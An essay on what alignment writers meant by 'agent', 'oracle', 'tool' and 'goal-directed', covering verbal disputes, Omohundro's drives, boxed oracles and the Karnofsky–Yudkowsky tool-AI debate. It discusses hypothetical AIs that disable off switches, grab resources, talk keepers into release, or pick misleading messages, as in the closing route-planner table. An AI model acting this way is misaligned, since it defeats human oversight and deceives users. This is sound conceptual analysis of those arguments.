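# What alignment writers have meant by tool, oracle, agent, goal-directed and autonomous, and where the words misled them

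## What did "agent" already mean, and when is a dispute only about words?

AI alignment research tries to get artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do what people intend. Since the 2000s, alignment writers have argued about how dangerous very capable systems would be and whether some designs would be safer than others. Much of that argument depends on what kind of thing the system is. Some writers propose a "tool", or an "oracle" that only answers questions. Others reply that any system capable enough to be worth building will be an "agent", or "goal-directed", or "autonomous", and so will pursue aims that nobody gave it.

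Alignment writers took most of these words from philosophy, economics, law and computer science, where they already had several meanings, and then added their own. One view is that the loose wording did real damage, because people argued for years over claims they would otherwise have agreed on, or drew alarming conclusions from a definition. The opposite view is that the wording was a nuisance at most, and that the real disagreements were about how future systems would work and what people would do with them. Deciding between these views requires looking at each debate separately, and that first requires a list of what "agent" already meant and a way to tell when two people disagree only about a word.

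### Five inherited senses of "agent"

"Agent" comes from the Latin *agere*, to do or to drive. Benthall and Clark (2025) point out in *Validity Is What You Need* that in this basic sense anything that does anything is an agent. Chemists use the word about as broadly. Five narrower senses matter for AI.

Philosophers mostly reserve "agent" for beings that can act intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives the example of a person who intentionally turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar. Philosophers in the standard tradition count both as things she did, because she alerted the burglar by doing something on purpose. The usual theory adds that an act is intentional when suitable mental states, such as a belief and a desire, cause it in the right way. Donald Davidson, who laid the groundwork for the theory, thought that only humans qualify, because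 he believed such states require language. Other philosophers accept simpler kinds of agency that involve no inner representation of the world, so even philosophers don't agree on what the word means.

In economics, an agent is something that makes decisions, according to Bent (2025) in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*. The formal version uses a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose a commuter rates arriving by train at 10, taking the slow bus at 7 and having her train cancelled at 0. If the railway cancels one train in five, choosing the train is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so an economist's agent would choose it over the bus. The calculation describes her choice whether or not she did any arithmetic or has any feelings about the options.

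In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, as an estate agent does when selling a client's house. Benthall and Clark stress that the legal agent's own goals don't matter, because the purpose comes from the principal. So a lawyer who hears a system called "an agent" may picture something acting on instructions, while an economist pictures something with its own preferences.

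The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines "agent" much more broadly. UMBC's *Intelligent Agents*, a set of university course notes, gives the definition as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through actuators, meaning motors, switches or anything else that has an effect. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a revision of slides from the same book, lists humans, robots and thermostats as agents. The slides also define an agent formally, as a function from the history of what a system has perceived to an action. Suppose a toy vacuum cleaner looks after two squares, sucking if its current square is dirty and moving to the other if it is clean. It counts as an agent in the textbook sense, even though it has no wishes and no plan longer than a single step.

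Russell and Norvig also use a more demanding definition. Benthall and Clark report that, when separating agents from mere programs, they expect an agent to run under its own control, persist over time, adapt to change and take on goals. A thermostat may not qualify, since it adapts to very little. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, does count a thermostat as an agent. They write that it has preferences embedded in it, such as a pleasant room temperature, though it arguably does not know them. They treat an agent's having purposes as a modelling assumption. It can suit one application to model a drug-sniffing dog as purposive, and another to model a dog as part of the surroundings.

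The remaining sense comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. The system tries actions, the training set-up scores the results with a number called the reward, and the procedure adjusts the system so that it tends to score higher. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, Sutton and Barto call the "learner and decision maker" the agent and everything else its environment. In one example, the agent decides whether a robot that collects empty soda cans should search, wait or go home to recharge. The reward is 1 for each can collected and minus 3 if the battery runs flat and the robot has to be rescued.

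Sutton and Barto usually treat a robot's motors, linkages and sensors as part of the environment, not the agent. They also assign the reward calculation to the environment, even when it happens inside the machine, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Although "controller", the engineers' term, would fit the mathematics equally well, they explain in a footnote that they use "agent" because it is meaningful to a wider audience.

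That mathematics is closely related to the economist's. Benthall and Clark trace both to Richard Bellman's equation, which defines the value of a situation as the highest total any available action can give, adding its immediate payoff to the discounted value of the situation it leads to. They also warn that many trivial systems satisfy the equation, so a system can meet the formal criterion and not be much of an agent in any other sense.

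Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, fit none of these senses neatly. A language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Companies then usually adjust it by reinforcement learning on people's ratings of its answers. We can't say whether the result is an agent until we choose a sense of "agent".

### A thermostat and an office manager

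Verdicts on two ordinary cases come apart quickly.

| Sense of "agent" | Thermostat | Office manager at a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Philosopher's | No, it has no intentions | Yes |
| Economist's | Only as a way of describing its switching | Yes, she has preferences about pay, hours and much else |
| Lawyer's | No, it represents nobody | Yes, when she signs a contract for the firm |
| AI textbook's | Yes | Yes |
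| Reinforcement learning's | No, nothing trains it | Only if a researcher models her learning that way, and then her muscles count as environment |

The claim "an agent's purposes are its own" is roughly true of the manager in the economist's sense of "agent", but false of the same manager in the lawyer's sense, because when she signs for the firm, the purpose is the firm's. The claim is hardly worth asserting or denying of the thermostat.

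An argument can go wrong by switching between the two senses of "agent". Someone might argue that a thermostat is an agent because it takes in information and acts on it, that agents have purposes and make plans to achieve them, and that the thermostat therefore makes plans. This is equivocation, because "agent" has one sense in the first step and another in the second. The mistake is easy to spot with a thermostat but much easier to miss with an unfamiliar AI system, partly because the conclusion might be true. Equivocation makes the argument invalid, but it does not show that the conclusion is false, and there may be better grounds for it.

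### The warning of 1995

Computer scientists noticed early that "agent" was hard to define. In their survey *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeat Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses their community just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses AI researchers at large. They then distinguish a weak notion of agency from a stronger one.

An agent in the weak sense has four properties. It operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state (autonomy). It communicates with other agents (social ability), responds to changes in its environment in good time (reactivity), and takes the initiative toward goals (pro-activeness). This is fairly demanding for a "weak" notion. The thermostat meets the textbook definition but not this one, because it doesn't communicate with other agents or take the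 initiative.

The stronger notion adds that people either conceptualise or implement the system in terms usually reserved for humans: knowledge, belief, intention, obligation. Implementing a system with beliefs means building something into it, whereas conceptualising it that way only means describing it in those terms, and almost anything can be described like that. Wooldridge and Jennings borrow an example from Yoav Shoham, who observed that one can coherently treat a light switch as a "(very cooperative) agent" that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. Shoham objected that the description doesn't help us, because we already understand the switch in simpler terms. Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description needs such mental vocabulary. On that criterion, whether something is an agent can depend on how much the observer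 knows about how it works. An AI system that nobody understands might count as an agent today and stop counting as one once somebody works out the mechanism.

The two did not mind the disagreement itself. If people are building useful applications, they wrote, it hardly matters whether they agree on terminology. But they warned that without discussion "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to abuse and misuse. The word already covered a wide range of programs. Jennings (1995) lists as agents both the wizard that offered tips to users of Microsoft Excel and expert systems with thousands of lines of code.

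Thirty years later, Bent quotes the warning and argues that the dilution has happened, with each company that sells language-model products offering its own definition. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, still need to tell software engineers that agency "means something rather different in philosophy and ethics". All this shows that alignment writers inherited a word whose own specialists had given up on a single definition, but it doesn't prove that the confusion led anyone to a false belief about AI risk.

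### Taking the word away

Two people are having a verbal dispute when they use a word differently and each thinks the other is denying a fact. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) opens with a well-known example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them, and the dispute is about whether the man goes round the squirrel.

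James settled it by distinguishing two meanings of "go round". Chalmers wants a procedure that works even when nobody can produce neat definitions, and he calls it the method of elimination:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, where that disagreement is part of the original one. As a rough test, reasonable parties who came to agree on the new sentence, whichever way it came out, would then agree on the old one too.
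3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about that instead. If there is none, it was almost certainly about the word.

Suppose Anna says the man goes round the squirrel and Ben says he doesn't, and both are then forbidden to use the phrase "go round". Anna says the man was north of the squirrel, then east, then south, then west, and Ben agrees. Ben says the man was never behind the squirrel, because it faced him the whole time, and Anna agrees. They can go on to discuss the length of the walk and the speed of the squirrel and still find nothing to disagree about.

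In a second version of the case, Anna and Ben both take "going round" to mean passing in front, to the side and behind, but Anna thinks the squirrel stopped halfway and Ben thinks it kept pace. With the phrase banned, they still disagree about whether "at some point the man stood behind the squirrel", and only information about the squirrel will settle it. They began with the same words in both versions, which is why Chalmers says that a question is never verbal in itself, only between particular people with a particular background of agreement.

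Disputes are often partly verbal and partly substantive, and Chalmers allows for this. He also allows for merely verbal agreement, where people accept the same sentence but mean different things by it. When people argue over "what is X?", he suggests replacing the word with numbered terms and having each side say what they believe about each one. For example, "agent₁" could mean something that perceives and acts, and "agent₂" something that acts on intentions. Some may insist that they still disagree about which is *really* agency. Chalmers answers that once they agree on everything else about agent₁ and agent₂, little is left to dispute except how to use a word.

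Usage sometimes matters. Whether an act counts as "murder" can decide a trial, and "torture" carries a judgement that remains even after its senses are listed. A law on "autonomous" systems raises the same difficulty. Chalmers offers the method as a heuristic, with one known exception. If a language had only one moral term, banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. He thinks such cases are rare in English and involve only very basic concepts.

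Alignment writers mostly know the idea from an earlier and blunter version in *Taboo Your Words*, a blog post by Yudkowsky (2008), one of the first people to write at length about AI risk. He asks people to restate their claims without the disputed word, and names the method after the party game in which players must convey a word without saying it. In his example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound and Barry says that it does not. Once they stop using the word "sound", it is clear that Albert means acoustic vibrations and Barry means auditory experiences, so they don't disagree. Yudkowsky also gives the opposite case, in which a shared word hides a real disagreement. Two people both call Socrates "human", but only one expects him to die after drinking hemlock. He guessed that futurists who agreed AI would arrive within thirty years would turn out to expect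 quite different things if they had to describe what they expected without the term "AI".

Chalmers is happy to coin numbered substitutes for a disputed word, but Yudkowsky warns against inventing any new term and tells people to describe outward observations and inner mechanisms instead. The comments under his post show that this is harder than it sounds. When a reader asked what "Friendly AI" meant without the word "friendly", someone answered with "shared strong attractors in human high-level reflective aspiration", and the reader reasonably asked for those words to go as well. People also have to suspect the right word before they can ban it, and another commenter noticed that the hemlock quarrel might itself be verbal, if one man meant the poisonous herb and the other a conifer.

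### Four questions for each debate

Applied to arguments about AI, the method comes down to four questions:

1. What did each side mean by the word, going by what they wrote at the time?
2. How does the claim read without it?
3. What disagreement remains?
4. Does the conclusion change?

Chalmers's procedure covers the first three. The fourth is included because a dispute can be partly verbal without that changing the case for or against a danger.

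Suppose one person says that a thermostat is an agent and will therefore resist anyone who tries to switch it off, and another says that it isn't an agent and won't resist. By "agent", the first means something that perceives and acts, and the second means something that has intentions. They agree that the thermostat senses the temperature, controls a heater and has no intentions. They still disagree about whether it will resist, which is a question of fact, but the first person's only reason for predicting resistance was the word "agent", so the prediction has no support. If the device were an AI system that writes and carries out long plans, the first person could cite that behaviour as evidence, and the second would have to address it.

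## What did early writers mean by an oracle, and did they assume that AI has goals?

Between about 2000 and 2014, a few writers predicted that a very capable AI would protect itself and gather resources, even if people had built it only to answer questions. They usually reasoned that it would do so because it would have goals. So it matters what they meant by "goal" and why they thought an AI must have one.

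Yudkowsky at first assumed that an AI would have goals. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0: The Analysis and Design of Benevolent Goal Architectures* (2001), he treated the choice of goals as the open question and used "Friendly" to mean an AI whose goals are good for people. By 2004 he had begun to distrust the vocabulary. He put a "Misleading terminology alert" on the first page of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), warning that he would keep writing "Artificial Intelligence" although "Really Powerful Optimization Process" was more accurate.

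### From a small target to a goal

Yudkowsky uses "optimization process" to mean anything that reliably produces results that chance would almost never produce. A process is more powerful if it can hit a smaller target in a larger space of possibilities. Ten shuffled cards can be in any of 3,628,800 orders, and a sorting program finds the one ascending order every time, so it counts as a very weak optimization process. Natural selection is a much stronger one, and it produced eyes and brains without any foresight. An optimization process therefore doesn't need wishes, plans or even a fixed target. Yudkowsky's list of ways to wipe out humanity includes a self-modifying system that "does not maintain an invariant optimization target", with directed evolution as his example.

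He applied the idea to oracles in a blog post, *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). People kept suggesting to him that an AI which only answered questions wouldn't need any goals. His reply, in steps, was roughly this:

1. To answer hard questions, the system must decide what to think about, make sense of its data and pick good answers out of a vast number of bad ones. It must also have improved its own code enough to be able to do all this.
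2. A random arrangement of the computer's memory would almost never do these things, so the system has to hit a narrow target.
3. It therefore needs a goal, namely answering questions.
4. That goal gives rise to subgoals, such as improving its code and acquiring information.
5. A powerful process with such subgoals is dangerous unless it shares our values.

He thought people missed this because they don't notice most of their own goals. When someone asks you the time, you answer "7:30" without noticing that you wanted anything, but you had to want to answer, and you had earlier wanted a watch.

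The argument as written equivocates between two meanings of "goal". In step 3 the word can only mean the target that the system hits, because steps 1 and 2 established nothing more. In step 4 it means something the system uses to choose further actions. The sorting program has a very narrow target, yet it never tries to get more memory so as to sort better, because it chooses only among arrangements of cards. Yudkowsky anticipated the complaint and allowed that readers could "quibble about terminology", but insisted that the optimization pressure had to be there. He was right about that, but what the pressure leads to depends on the options the system is choosing between.

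One of his premises partly fills the gap. A system that rewrites its own code, and keeps the rewrites that will make it perform better, is choosing actions by their later effects. If a capable oracle could only come about in that way, step 4 would have some support. But this is a claim about how people will build such systems, and it needs its own evidence. *Oracle AI*, a later summary on the LessWrong forum's wiki, does not mention the gap and treats selecting correct beliefs from incorrect ones as "by definition" an optimization process which has a goal.

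In the comments under the post, Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, described a machine that takes in data, updates a huge probability distribution and halts. People could then look up how likely one event was, given another. A commenter called Vladimir answered that accurate belief is "a goal (implicit narrow target) like any other" and so brings the usual subgoal of acquiring resources. Legg asked why it would, since he saw his machine as just a fancy version of GZIP, the file-compression program. Vladimir conceded that the argument wasn't conclusive and that he still couldn't fully explain why some systems reach outside the box while a PC running a complicated algorithm does not.

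Yudkowsky's better objection was that a machine searching through arbitrary programs for ones that predict its data well might find, and then run, a dangerous self-improving AI. Legg agreed that this could be a problem, but said he had in mind a fixed statistical method that did no such open-ended search. Yudkowsky asked whether that method could infer Newton's laws, because otherwise it fell well short of an oracle. Legg thought it might approximate the laws' effect, and accepted that it might not count as an oracle in Yudkowsky's sense.

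By then they were disagreeing about whether a fixed prediction method could be powerful enough to be useful, or whether anything that powerful must search through programs, some of them dangerous. The word "goal" no longer mattered to the argument, which was now about engineering, and neither of them could have settled it in 2008.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The argument people usually cite for AI self-protection comes from *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007). He claimed that certain "drives" will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it, so the word doesn't imply any feeling.

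Omohundro's introduction defines an artificial intelligence as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world", so "of any design" covers only systems that have goals. Karnofsky (2012), co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, quoted that definition in a critique that LessWrong reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, and complained that it assumes the premise he was disputing.

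Omohundro set out the reasoning most plainly in a ten-minute talk in March 2008, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He asked the audience to imagine a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to modify itself, because better algorithms would improve all its future play. It has a reason to make its goal explicit and protect it, because a careless modification might change the goal, and the robot would serve its present goal badly from then on. It has a reason to stop anyone from turning it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. And it has a reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, whoever gets hurt, because these help with almost any goal. He concluded that, without careful design, the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

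An example shows what the self-protection step assumes. Suppose the robot's score is the number of games it will play, and it could play 1,000. If it leaves its off switch alone, there is a 50% chance that somebody turns it off before it starts, so its expected score is 0.5 × 1,000 = 500. If it first spends ten games' worth of time disabling the switch, it plays 990, so a system that picks the option with the higher expected score disables the switch.

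The result depends on three features of the robot. Its score counts future games, its available actions include tampering with the switch, and it can predict what tampering will do. An ordinary chess program has none of these features. It rates legal moves by how well they help win the current game, and no legal move disables a switch. Responsible Intelligent Systems (2018), a research group at Utrecht University, objected in the blog post *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space that the program searches. This is true of chess programs, but not of the robot Omohundro described, which models the room it is standing in.

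Without the definition, the argument becomes conditional. If a system chooses real-world actions by their long-run effect on some score, then for most scores it will tend to protect itself and gather resources. That claim still holds, and it is alarming enough. Omohundro himself later stated it conditionally. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) confines the claim to rational agents in its title, and Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, began that sentence with "If your goal is to play good chess". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, also said explicitly that he was writing about "artificial agents" with final goals.

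The claim isn't justified for systems "of any design", because a definition can't guarantee that the systems people build will choose in this way. Omohundro made this mistake as well as his readers. In the talk, he extended the conclusion to "all the systems we have discussed at this conference", whatever their architecture.

The two drives also have different requirements. Self-protection requires a score that covers future results, because an oracle scored only on its present answer gains nothing from still being switched on tomorrow. Resource acquisition can happen even within one answer, if more computing power would improve the answer and the system has some way to get it.

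### Three things called an oracle

Writers of the period used "oracle" for three quite different proposals.

One kind of oracle was a *boxed mind*, an AI whose aims may be hostile. Its keepers rely on confinement, letting it do nothing except exchange messages with them. Yudkowsky's standard reply was that "human beings are not secure systems", so the AI might talk a keeper into letting it out. He had role-played the AI himself in what he called the AI-Box Experiment.

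Another was an *answer-maximiser*, an AI with a utility function that gives high scores to good answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, apparently the first to suggest oracles (Pablo, *Oracle AI*, Effective Altruism Forum), had this kind in mind. In an email to the SL4 mailing list, Bostrom (2005) wrote of giving the AI "the goal to answer questions" under simple constraints. For example, it might have five seconds to find the most accurate answer it could, using only certain circuits and sources, and then print ten pages. He thought this would be easier to specify than a goal of remaking the world as humanity would wish. If the limits held, they would also remove most of the AI's reason for either of Omohundro's drives.

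Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could write the limits down. In *Dreams of Friendliness* he considered a crude version, a utility function that assigns minus infinity to any effect on the world other than through answers. Because a spinning hard drive slightly moves the objects around it, every possible action scores minus infinity, and the function can't rank them. Bostrom's version was more careful because it allowed the circuits to operate, but someone still has to specify which side effects count.

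The remaining proposal was an *answer-calculator*, a program that works out an answer and displays it, without scoring the state of the world. Legg's probability machine is one. Karnofsky described another in a May 2011 phone call with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worried about AI risk. In the transcript, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky asks why a computer that can calculate the results of possible actions couldn't simply report them, which is "what some call 'Oracle AI'". Tallinn answers that such a system might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce its answer, which is a sensible worry about an answer-maximiser, but Karnofsky had described an answer-calculator.

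Tallinn and Karnofsky cleared this up by email within two days. Tallinn wrote "ah, i see" and said he hadn't considered that scenario. Karnofsky then wrote the program out in two lines, one that calls a prediction function and one that prints the result. Their remaining disagreement was about substance. Tallinn argued that someone could attach a trivial "master" program that kept asking the oracle what to do next and then did it, and that nearly every AI system has parts that maximise something. Karnofsky agreed that the program would be enormously dangerous, but mostly because its user could get whatever they wanted. The exchange is decent evidence that the loose word caused a real misunderstanding, and that two patient people could resolve it quickly.

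By 2012 Karnofsky had stopped calling the answer-calculator an "oracle" and called it a "tool" instead. He said that in the discussions he had seen, an oracle meant a hostile AI trapped in a box. He mentioned the answer-maximiser as "a different interpretation". In the forum argument that followed, one commenter objected that this interpretation was the standard one, cited a 2007 email from Yudkowsky as proof, and said this settled the matter. Another replied that Karnofsky was trying to describe a third kind of system, so it hardly mattered which of the other two was standard.

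The objector had a point about the history, since Bostrom's email is older still and clearly describes an answer-maximiser, but the literature was less consistent than that. *Thinking Inside the Box*, the main academic treatment, was published by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom in 2012. It defines an oracle as an AI that doesn't act in the world except by answering questions, which could describe any of the three. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI*, the paper then discusses both physical confinement and the difficulty of programming an AI to do nothing but answer. It concludes, cautiously, that oracles are probably safer than unrestricted AI. A reader could have taken either of the disputed meanings from it. The reply to the objector was also right, because settling which meaning was standard would not have shown whether an answer-calculator was possible or safe.

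### Bostrom's four kinds

Bostrom sorted out some of this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes four kinds of system.

| Kind | What it does | What separates it from the next kind |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | It leaves action to people, whereas a genie acts |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for another | It stops after each command, whereas a sovereign has an open-ended mandate |
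| Sovereign | Pursues broad and perhaps very long-range aims without further orders | Its designers mean it to pursue goals, whereas a tool's designers do not |
| Tool | Computes results, as ordinary software does | |

The first two distinctions concern how much the system does before a person steps in. Bostrom thought people could eventually achieve the same things with any of these systems, since someone could ask an oracle how to build a genie. The distinctions mattered to him because the systems allow different precautions. People can box an oracle and also try to give it modest aims, so his "oracle" covers both the boxed mind and the answer-maximiser.

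The distinction between a sovereign and a tool, by contrast, depends on whether the designers intend goal-directed behaviour. It doesn't settle what the finished system will do. Bostrom himself argued that a powerful enough search inside a tool could produce dangerous plans that nobody had intended. The answer-calculator counts as a tool under this distinction, although Karnofsky had called it an oracle three years earlier.

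### "An oracle is safe"

People who asserted or denied this sentence meant at least three things by "oracle", so they were discussing different claims. If an oracle is a boxed mind, the sentence means that a system that would harm people if it could won't manage to, because it can only send them messages. If an oracle is an answer-maximiser, the sentence means that a system that does whatever earns its answers the highest score won't do anything harmful along the way, because the designers have ruled that out. If an oracle is an answer-calculator, the sentence means that a program that only computes and displays will do only that, which is close to true by definition.

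Each kind of oracle leaves a different question open. For the boxed mind, the question is whether the box and the people guarding it could contain it. For the answer-maximiser, it is whether anyone can write the constraints, a factual question on which Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed. Yudkowsky thought the best possible oracle was one whose builders had skipped none of the hard problems of Friendly AI. Even so, he wrote in the comments to *Dreams of Friendliness* that he reconsidered the idea about once a year to ask how much safety it would add. For the answer-calculator, it is Legg's question of whether such a program can be powerful enough to be useful without a search that turns up something worse.

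Nobody showed that an answer-calculator must have goals and will therefore grab resources, so that claim does not hold for *every* oracle. But an oracle on any of the three readings can still be dangerous, whatever its goals, because people may act on its answers. In 2005, in the mailing-list message that Bostrom was answering, Michael Wilson pointed out that if you ask an oracle for a plan and carry it out, you have let it reshape the world through you. Legg and Karnofsky both thought the machine itself need not have goals, but they agreed that people could do terrible things with its answers. Most precautions for an answer-calculator would therefore have to cover who may ask, what they may ask and who checks the answers before anyone acts on them.

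## Did Karnofsky and Yudkowsky mean the same thing by tool AI?

Karnofsky's answer-calculator became the subject of a public argument in 2012, when he explained why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, the small non-profit where Yudkowsky worked on Friendly AI. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute. One of Karnofsky's three main objections was that it ignored the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Yudkowsky replied that the difference provided much less safety than Karnofsky thought. For much of the exchange, but not all of it, they had different machines in mind.

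### Google Maps for everything

The proposal took shape a year earlier. After Karnofsky and Tallinn clarified what each meant by "oracle", they kept emailing until late June 2011. Tallinn thought even an oracle might have an implicit goal of making its answers likely to be true. Karnofsky replied that the institute's supporters kept telling him this, but that it had only made sense to him for programs built to rewrite their own code or collect their own data.

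So he wrote out some pseudocode, meaning a sketch of a program that no computer could run as it stands. He called the system "Google Maps AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system at least as capable as people in more or less every field. The sketch goes like this:

1. Read the user's request and turn it into a rule for scoring outcomes.
2. Take each action on a fixed list and predict, from a fixed set of data, what would happen if somebody did it.
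3. Score each predicted outcome and remember the best action so far.
4. Report the best action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

Karnofsky asked which of these functions worried Tallinn. Only the prediction step had to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and Karnofsky pictured it as the human method of prediction, run on better hardware with more data. Tallinn picked the prediction step, which he later called "a rug" with all the potential issues swept underneath. His reasons were that a function that can foresee the results of any plan contains most of what people fear about AGI, and that naming it in one line doesn't show that it runs without side effects. Karnofsky thought of prediction as a long calculation like any other. People can work out what an action would do without doing it, and he didn't see why a computer couldn't.

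Karnofsky and Tallinn also disagreed about how capable a tool AI would be. Tallinn suspected that it was either a narrow program, safe only because it was worse than people at something important, or "an oracle in disguise". Karnofsky didn't accept that it was narrow. He thought it could design superweapons and cure every disease but might still be unable to improve its own method of prediction, a kind of method that evolution had needed millions of years of trial and error to produce.

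By the end, Karnofsky and Tallinn were arguing about probabilities. Tallinn said Karnofsky's argument would work only if the first AGI was a tool, it had no side effects, and nobody could use it to make another kind of AGI. If each condition had an independent 50% chance, all three would hold only 12.5% of the time. Tallinn put the actual chance below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky thought their remaining disagreement was more about philosophy and guesses about how people would use such a machine than about computer science.

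### Two steps, four properties

Karnofsky (2012) gave a more compact public version in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He defined tools and agents as systems that first calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. An agent then executes that action, whereas a tool summarises the calculation in a user-friendly way, including what the action would probably lead to and which other actions also scored well.

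This use of "agent" is much narrower than the textbook's. A thermostat doesn't compare possible actions, so by Karnofsky's definition it is neither an agent nor a tool.

He argued that programmers can nearly always swap one ending for the other. Watson, IBM's quiz program, answered aloud on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have displayed its top candidate answers with their scores instead. He also suspected, without being "highly confident", that intelligence always involves listing actions and scoring them before performing any. If so, a programmer could always leave out the last step.

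His word "tool" covered four properties at once, and a system can lack any one of them.

| Property of Karnofsky's tool | A system that lacks it |
|---|---|
| It does not execute its plan | A route planner wired to the steering wheel |
| It does not choose its behaviour to push up a single overall quantity | A program that picks news headlines to get the most clicks |
| It works from a fixed data set | A route planner that sends drivers down a road to measure the traffic |
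| It displays its results honestly | A route planner that hides free roads because a toll company pays it to |

The headline program only displays text, so in one sense it executes nothing. But it chooses the text for its effect on readers, which is what Karnofsky wanted to exclude. Google Maps, as he described it, has all four properties, which is probably why one word seemed enough.

Karnofsky used "maximise" in step 1 to mean that the program looks for the action that *would* give the highest P, reports it and stops. It doesn't choose its own outputs so as to make P higher. He granted that someone could fit a utility function to what Google Maps does, as to any behaviour, but no such function drives it. He wrote that it was a category error to say that such a program "wants" something.

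Karnofsky had answers to some obvious worries. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting some and explain why, and people could gradually stop reviewing its recommendations as they proved sound. If someone used the tool to improve its own code, the process could end after a set number of rounds and produce another tool.

Karnofsky claimed only that tools were "much safer" than agents, not that they were safe. He was comparing them with an agent that acts on the world under a utility function its designers believe to be Friendly. He put the chance of catastrophe from such an agent above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best experts had checked the argument for its safety. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and conceded that the institute had not addressed the point about tools in clear writing.

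### The "planning Oracle"

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, began by renaming the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". This brought back the word "oracle", which Karnofsky had just given up because of its associations. It also shifted attention from Google Maps to a machine that plans better than humanity in every field.

Yudkowsky's first objection to the pseudocode was that it loops through every possible action. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A standard method called A* search repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance left. A faster version gives the estimate extra weight, but guarantees only a route within a known factor of the best one. If the best route takes 40 minutes and the factor is 1.5, the program might return any route that takes up to 60 minutes, depending on the details of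 the search. Yudkowsky concluded that a general planner's answers would reflect both what the user asked for and which plans its search can easily generate.

Yudkowsky then turned to the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check a proposed solution exactly by counting its moves. Yet mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. No unaided brain can do what that program does, but people were able to study the structure of the puzzle and write code that works quite differently from their own thinking. So Yudkowsky argued that a machine that beats humanity's best efforts would have to do original computer science and write its own programs, not just run the human method of prediction on faster hardware.

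This is a good objection to Karnofsky's picture of the prediction step, but it doesn't show that the machine must carry out its plans. A program that invents a new algorithm for the cube can still print the solution and stop. The example does suggest that the programmers may not know what happens during step 1. One commenter made this point more clearly than the reply had, saying that a system that does extended research and writes new programs for internal experiments is probably both more effective and riskier than a chess program with a fixed search.

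Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the plans. The full explanation for a pawn move by Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI's plan is to cure cancer with a protein encoded by a certain DNA sequence, people may have no way to verify that the protein will fold as predicted. Someone might test it in a laboratory, but many plans can't be tried on a small scale first.

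Readers disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had answered Karnofsky at all. Some objected that Google Maps exists and does no original computer science, so an argument about machines that do doesn't apply to it. Others pointed to the emails with Tallinn, in which Karnofsky had said he did not mean a narrow program. I think both groups had a point, because Karnofsky's evidence came from ordinary software while his claim was about a machine that could invent superweapons. Yudkowsky attacked something far more capable than Google Maps and somewhat more capable than the pseudocode, but fairly close to what Karnofsky hoped the machine would do.

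### A route planner that chooses its words

The part of Yudkowsky's reply most relevant to the word "tool" is about the last line of the pseudocode, which reports the plan. He and Karnofsky had different programs in mind for that line. Karnofsky treated it as an interface, like the map on a phone. Yudkowsky translated it into a more ambitious program that models the user and the universe, predicts how well the user's beliefs will match reality, and selects an explanation on that basis.

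Suppose Maya has to get to an airport. The motorway takes 40 minutes and the coast road takes 50. She prefers the coast road, and she adds ten minutes to any time a computer gives her. A route-planning program scores the routes by travel time and ranks the motorway first. If it then uses a fixed template to print both routes with their times, she still takes the coast road, and the program does nothing to change her choice.

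Now replace the template with a search over possible messages.

| Message | What Maya does and expects | What happens | Error in her belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Motorway 40 minutes, coast road 50" | Takes the coast road, expects 60 minutes | Arrives after 50 | 10 minutes |
| "Motorway 30 minutes, coast road 40" | Takes the coast road, expects 50 minutes | Arrives after 50 | None |
| "Coast road closed, motorway 40 minutes" | Takes the motorway, expects 50 minutes | Arrives after 40 | 10 minutes |
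| "You will not reach the airport today" | Stays at home, expects not to arrive | Does not arrive | None |

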